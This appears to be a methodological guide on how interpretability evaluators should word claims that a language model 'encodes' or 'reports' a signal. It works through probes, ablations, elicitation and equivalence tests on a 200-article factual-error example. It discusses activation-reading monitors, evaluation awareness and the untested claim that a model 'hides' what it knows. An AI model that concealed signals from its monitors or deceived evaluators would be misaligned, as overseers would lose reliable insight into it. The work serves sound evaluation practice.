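The study's coding rules treat "encodes" as one of the strongest causal claims, but its checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of mere association. Because the word is used both ways, an evaluator who writes that a model encodes a signal should say that she means only that a decoder can recover it.

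### Which purpose needs which sense

An outside monitor is a program that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm. The signal only has to be encoded in those activations, because the monitor itself reads it. Baker and colleagues call such a reader an external user. One of their examples is a login system that identifies people by their brain activity, regardless of what that activity does in the brain.

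Whether a model uses a signal may still matter indirectly. Baker and colleagues cite research on monkeys suggesting that the activity patterns that work well for controlling an external device are mostly well-established ones, which the brain presumably relies on. If a language model doesn't rely on a signal, further training could remove it without making the model worse at its tasks, so a developer should recheck the monitor after every update.

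To predict behaviour, an evaluator usually needs to find a signal that the network uses. Spillover activity, as in the apple example, can also predict a choice, but only until new conditions separate it from the activity that causes the choice. This limitation matters because evaluators mostly want to know what a model will do in conditions they haven't tested.

An evaluator can trust a model's own account of a signal only if the model can report that signal. The evidence has to come from the kinds of questions people will ask, because a model that reports well only after an expert has refined the prompt is of little help to someone who asks in ordinary words.

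An evaluator who wants to set an upper limit on what a model could do after more training needs elicitation tests, which try to bring out an ability with better prompts, worked examples or fine-tuning. If the model already encodes the signal in a simple format, that is a warning that training might work quickly, as it did when Laubrock added about 2,000 labelled news texts to a model's training. If the tests fail to bring out the ability, they set only a weak limit, since someone with more data or skill might succeed.

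### The procedure

1. Write down the purpose, the sense of "detect" it requires, and the result that would count against the claim.
2. Build matched cases that differ only in whether they contain the signal.
3. Measure the model's answers with a yes-or-no question, a forced choice and the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits.
4. Train a probe on separate cases and compare it with baselines, including a classifier that sees only the input.
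5. Change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's output changes.
6. Try to get the model to report the signal, and record all the help it receives.
7. Before believing a null result, run the same test on a case where it ought to succeed.
8. Word the result in the sense that the tests support.

Pohl and colleagues note that neuroscientists follow no general order when they study representation, and that a finding about one property often suggests a test of another. An evaluator can explore in the same way, but she then needs new cases for the final test, because the cases that suggested a hypothesis tend to support it.

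The probing and causal tests require access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes this access necessary for outside evaluators. Without it, an evaluator can still measure the model's answers and try to elicit reports, but she can't establish whether a model that doesn't report the signal encodes it.

### An example with 200 articles

A publisher wants to use a model to check short encyclopedia articles. It asks an evaluator whether editors can rely on the model when it reports no errors in an article. Relying on the model this way requires a reportable signal, so the evaluator decides in advance to answer no if the model reports fewer than half of the errors when asked directly. The publisher also wants to know whether a monitor could find the errors, which requires only an encoded signal.

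She takes 200 articles and makes two versions of each, one accurate and one with a single false date or place. Across the set, every date and place is true as often as it is false, so the words alone don't reveal which version contains the error.

When she asks whether an article contains a factual error, the model answers "yes" for 12 of the 200 faulty versions and 4 of the 200 accurate ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 1. If the answers were unrelated to the errors, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The yes-or-no answers alone don't settle whether the model can distinguish faulty articles from accurate ones.

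For the forced choice, she pairs each faulty article with an accurate article on another subject, because two versions of the same article would show the model exactly which detail to check. The model picks the faulty article in 142 of 200 pairs, nearly six standard deviations above the 100 expected from guessing. The d′ is about 0.78, with a standard error of 0.13. This doesn't establish that the model is better at comparing articles than at judging them one at a time, because the difference between the d′ values for the two tasks is no larger than its standard error.

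The logit gap gives a similar result for single articles, with an AUC of 0.70, equivalent to a d′ of 0.74. The model's logits therefore contain some evidence of errors even when it answers "no", and its strict criterion explains most of its failures to report them.

The choice of test also affects how many cases Ferrara needs. In a simulation, she found that 32 items would give a 95% interval for d′ about 1.2 wide. With 200 articles of each kind, her yes-or-no interval is still about 1.0 wide because "yes" answers are so rare. The forced-choice interval is about half as wide.

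Next, she trains a linear probe on other articles and applies it to the last token of the question, at a layer chosen in advance. The probe distinguishes faulty from accurate articles with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.52 for a classifier given only the words. So the activations encode whether an article contains an error, which the model can compute only by comparing the article with facts it learned in training.

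Even so, the probe would make a poor monitor. If she sets it to flag 1% of accurate articles, it will catch only about 30% of faulty ones, assuming the scores for each group follow normal curves of equal width. If one article in a hundred has an error, fewer than a quarter of the flagged articles will be faulty.

She tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. For every article, she replaces the component along the probe's direction with its average value, and the AUC of the logit gap falls from 0.70 to 0.58. When she instead makes changes along random directions that disturb the model's ordinary predictions just as much, the AUC stays between 0.68 and 0.71. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" therefore depend partly on what the probe reads.

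She then tells the model that half of the articles contain an error and asks about each one again. It now answers "yes" to 96 faulty articles and 41 accurate ones, for a d′ of 0.77. It also identifies the false detail in 58 of those 96 faulty articles, far more than it could by guessing. The model can therefore report the error to a modest degree, and the new information shifted its criterion but did not make it noticeably better at telling the articles apart.

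(If the signal were a change to the model's own activations, she would need another control. Ferrara proposes giving the visible text to a separate, unaltered model. The report counts as evidence of access to the internal change only if it is more accurate than that observer's guess.)

### Checking a null result

The evaluator also looks for an effect on a task that doesn't mention errors. She asks for a summary of each article and counts how many summaries include the date or place she varied. The summaries of 184 faulty articles and 187 accurate ones include it.

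A difference this small isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show there is no effect. Ferrara recommends using an equivalence test to find how large an effect the data can rule out. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed difference gives the smallest bound that the data support at the 5% level. Here that bound is about 6 percentage points, treating the two sets of summaries as independent. A publisher who would care about a 3-point effect needs more articles to rule one out.

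She also needs a known positive case, since summaries might be unable to show that the model noticed an error. She inserts glaring errors, such as a statement that Napoleon died in 1975, and the summaries leave out the false detail in 120 of 200 cases. The measure can therefore show an effect when there is one. Ferrara's fine-tuned model served the same purpose in his study of altered activations.

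The known positive has to resemble the case under test. If the summary test succeeds with glaring errors, that shows it can work, but it may still miss the weaker effect of an ordinary false date. The evaluator could try errors of varying severity to find where the summaries begin to change.

### What she may publish

The model reported 6% of the errors when asked plainly, far below the half that she had required. Even after she told it that errors were common, it reported only 48%. Her answer to the publisher is that editors can't rely on it. She may publish this sentence:

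When asked directly about 200 short articles that each contained one false date or place, the model reported 6% of the errors. However, its activations differed between faulty and accurate articles, and its scores for "yes" and "no" depended partly on that difference.

She may not publish this one:

> The model knows which articles contain errors but hides them from editors.

The model picked the wrong article in 29% of the forced choices, so "knows which" is too strong. "Hides" implies an intention to mislead, and she didn't test for one. The model may have answered "no" because it assumed that errors in encyclopedia articles are rare. Writing that the model can't detect factual errors would be equally misleading, because it detected them fairly often when she changed the question.

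Joshi and colleagues set similar limits on claims about refusal, a model's declining to help with a harmful request. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can report that effect for the conditions tested, but can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism or assume that the same change will work on new kinds of prompt.

The same approach covers the most common patterns of results.

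| Results | Permitted conclusion | Conclusion not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and answers at chance, no known positive | The tests found no sign of the signal | The model doesn't detect the signal |
| Probe and answers at chance, known positives succeed | Any effect on the answers is below the stated bound, and this probe can't read the signal at the layers tested | The network doesn't encode the signal anywhere |
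| Probe succeeds, but a classifier on the input does as well | A decoder can still recover the signal at this layer | The network worked out the signal |
| Probe beats its baselines, ablation has no effect | The network encodes the signal, and there is no evidence that this task uses it | The network ignores the signal |
| Probe beats its baselines, ablation changes the output more than matched controls do | The output depends partly on what the probe reads | The probe has found the only mechanism |
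| Steering changes the output, ablation doesn't | The model can respond to this direction | The model uses this direction on ordinary inputs |
| "No" to every case, forced choice above chance | The model can distinguish the cases when it compares them | The model is concealing the signal |
| Accurate reports on new cases, with few false alarms | The model can report the signal when asked in this way | The model will mention the signal unprompted |
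| Accurate reports only after fine-tuning | Training can enable the model to report the signal | The model could report the signal all along |

### Published guidance on reporting

Joshi and colleagues provide the most practical checklist for results of this kind. They ask researchers to name the quantity they measured, the kind of evidence their method gives and the kind their claim needs. If the claim needs more than the method gives, researchers should add an experiment or weaken the claim. They should also list the explanations they haven't ruled out, the variations they tried and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

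In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) say that researchers who make a causal claim should also list the assumptions under which their experiment supports it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. In the example, the assumption behind the ablation is that replacing one direction removes all the information about errors. If it doesn't, the fall from 0.70 to 0.58 probably understates how much the model uses that information, and the evaluator should say so.

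Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where no such section would appear. In a separate audit of ten papers, a single coder searched the main text and found no such section either, but Lin and Liu hadn't chosen these papers at random.

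More general standards help with elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard, requires developers to describe how they prompted a model, how they sampled its answers, which tools and supporting software it had, and any fine-tuning. Readers need these details to judge whether a model failed to report a signal because the attempt to elicit a report was weak. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information about models, benchmarks and test runs into one record, so readers can trace a broad claim to its evidence.

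A report can cite internal evidence that doesn't support its conclusion. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 policy passages. Some reports could draw on evidence from the activations of another model reading the same passage. In a control condition, Yoo supplied activation evidence from the wrong passage. The reports cited it almost as often, with 9.65 citations on average against 10.13 for the correct evidence.

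Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports in the control condition high marks for correctness even though the reports seriously misused the evidence. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The language model could get the policy right by reading the passage, so the activation evidence may have added little, and human auditors might be more careful. But anyone can apply Yoo's control to an evaluation. If the conclusion would stay the same after replacing the probe results with those for an unrelated signal, the original probe results don't support it.
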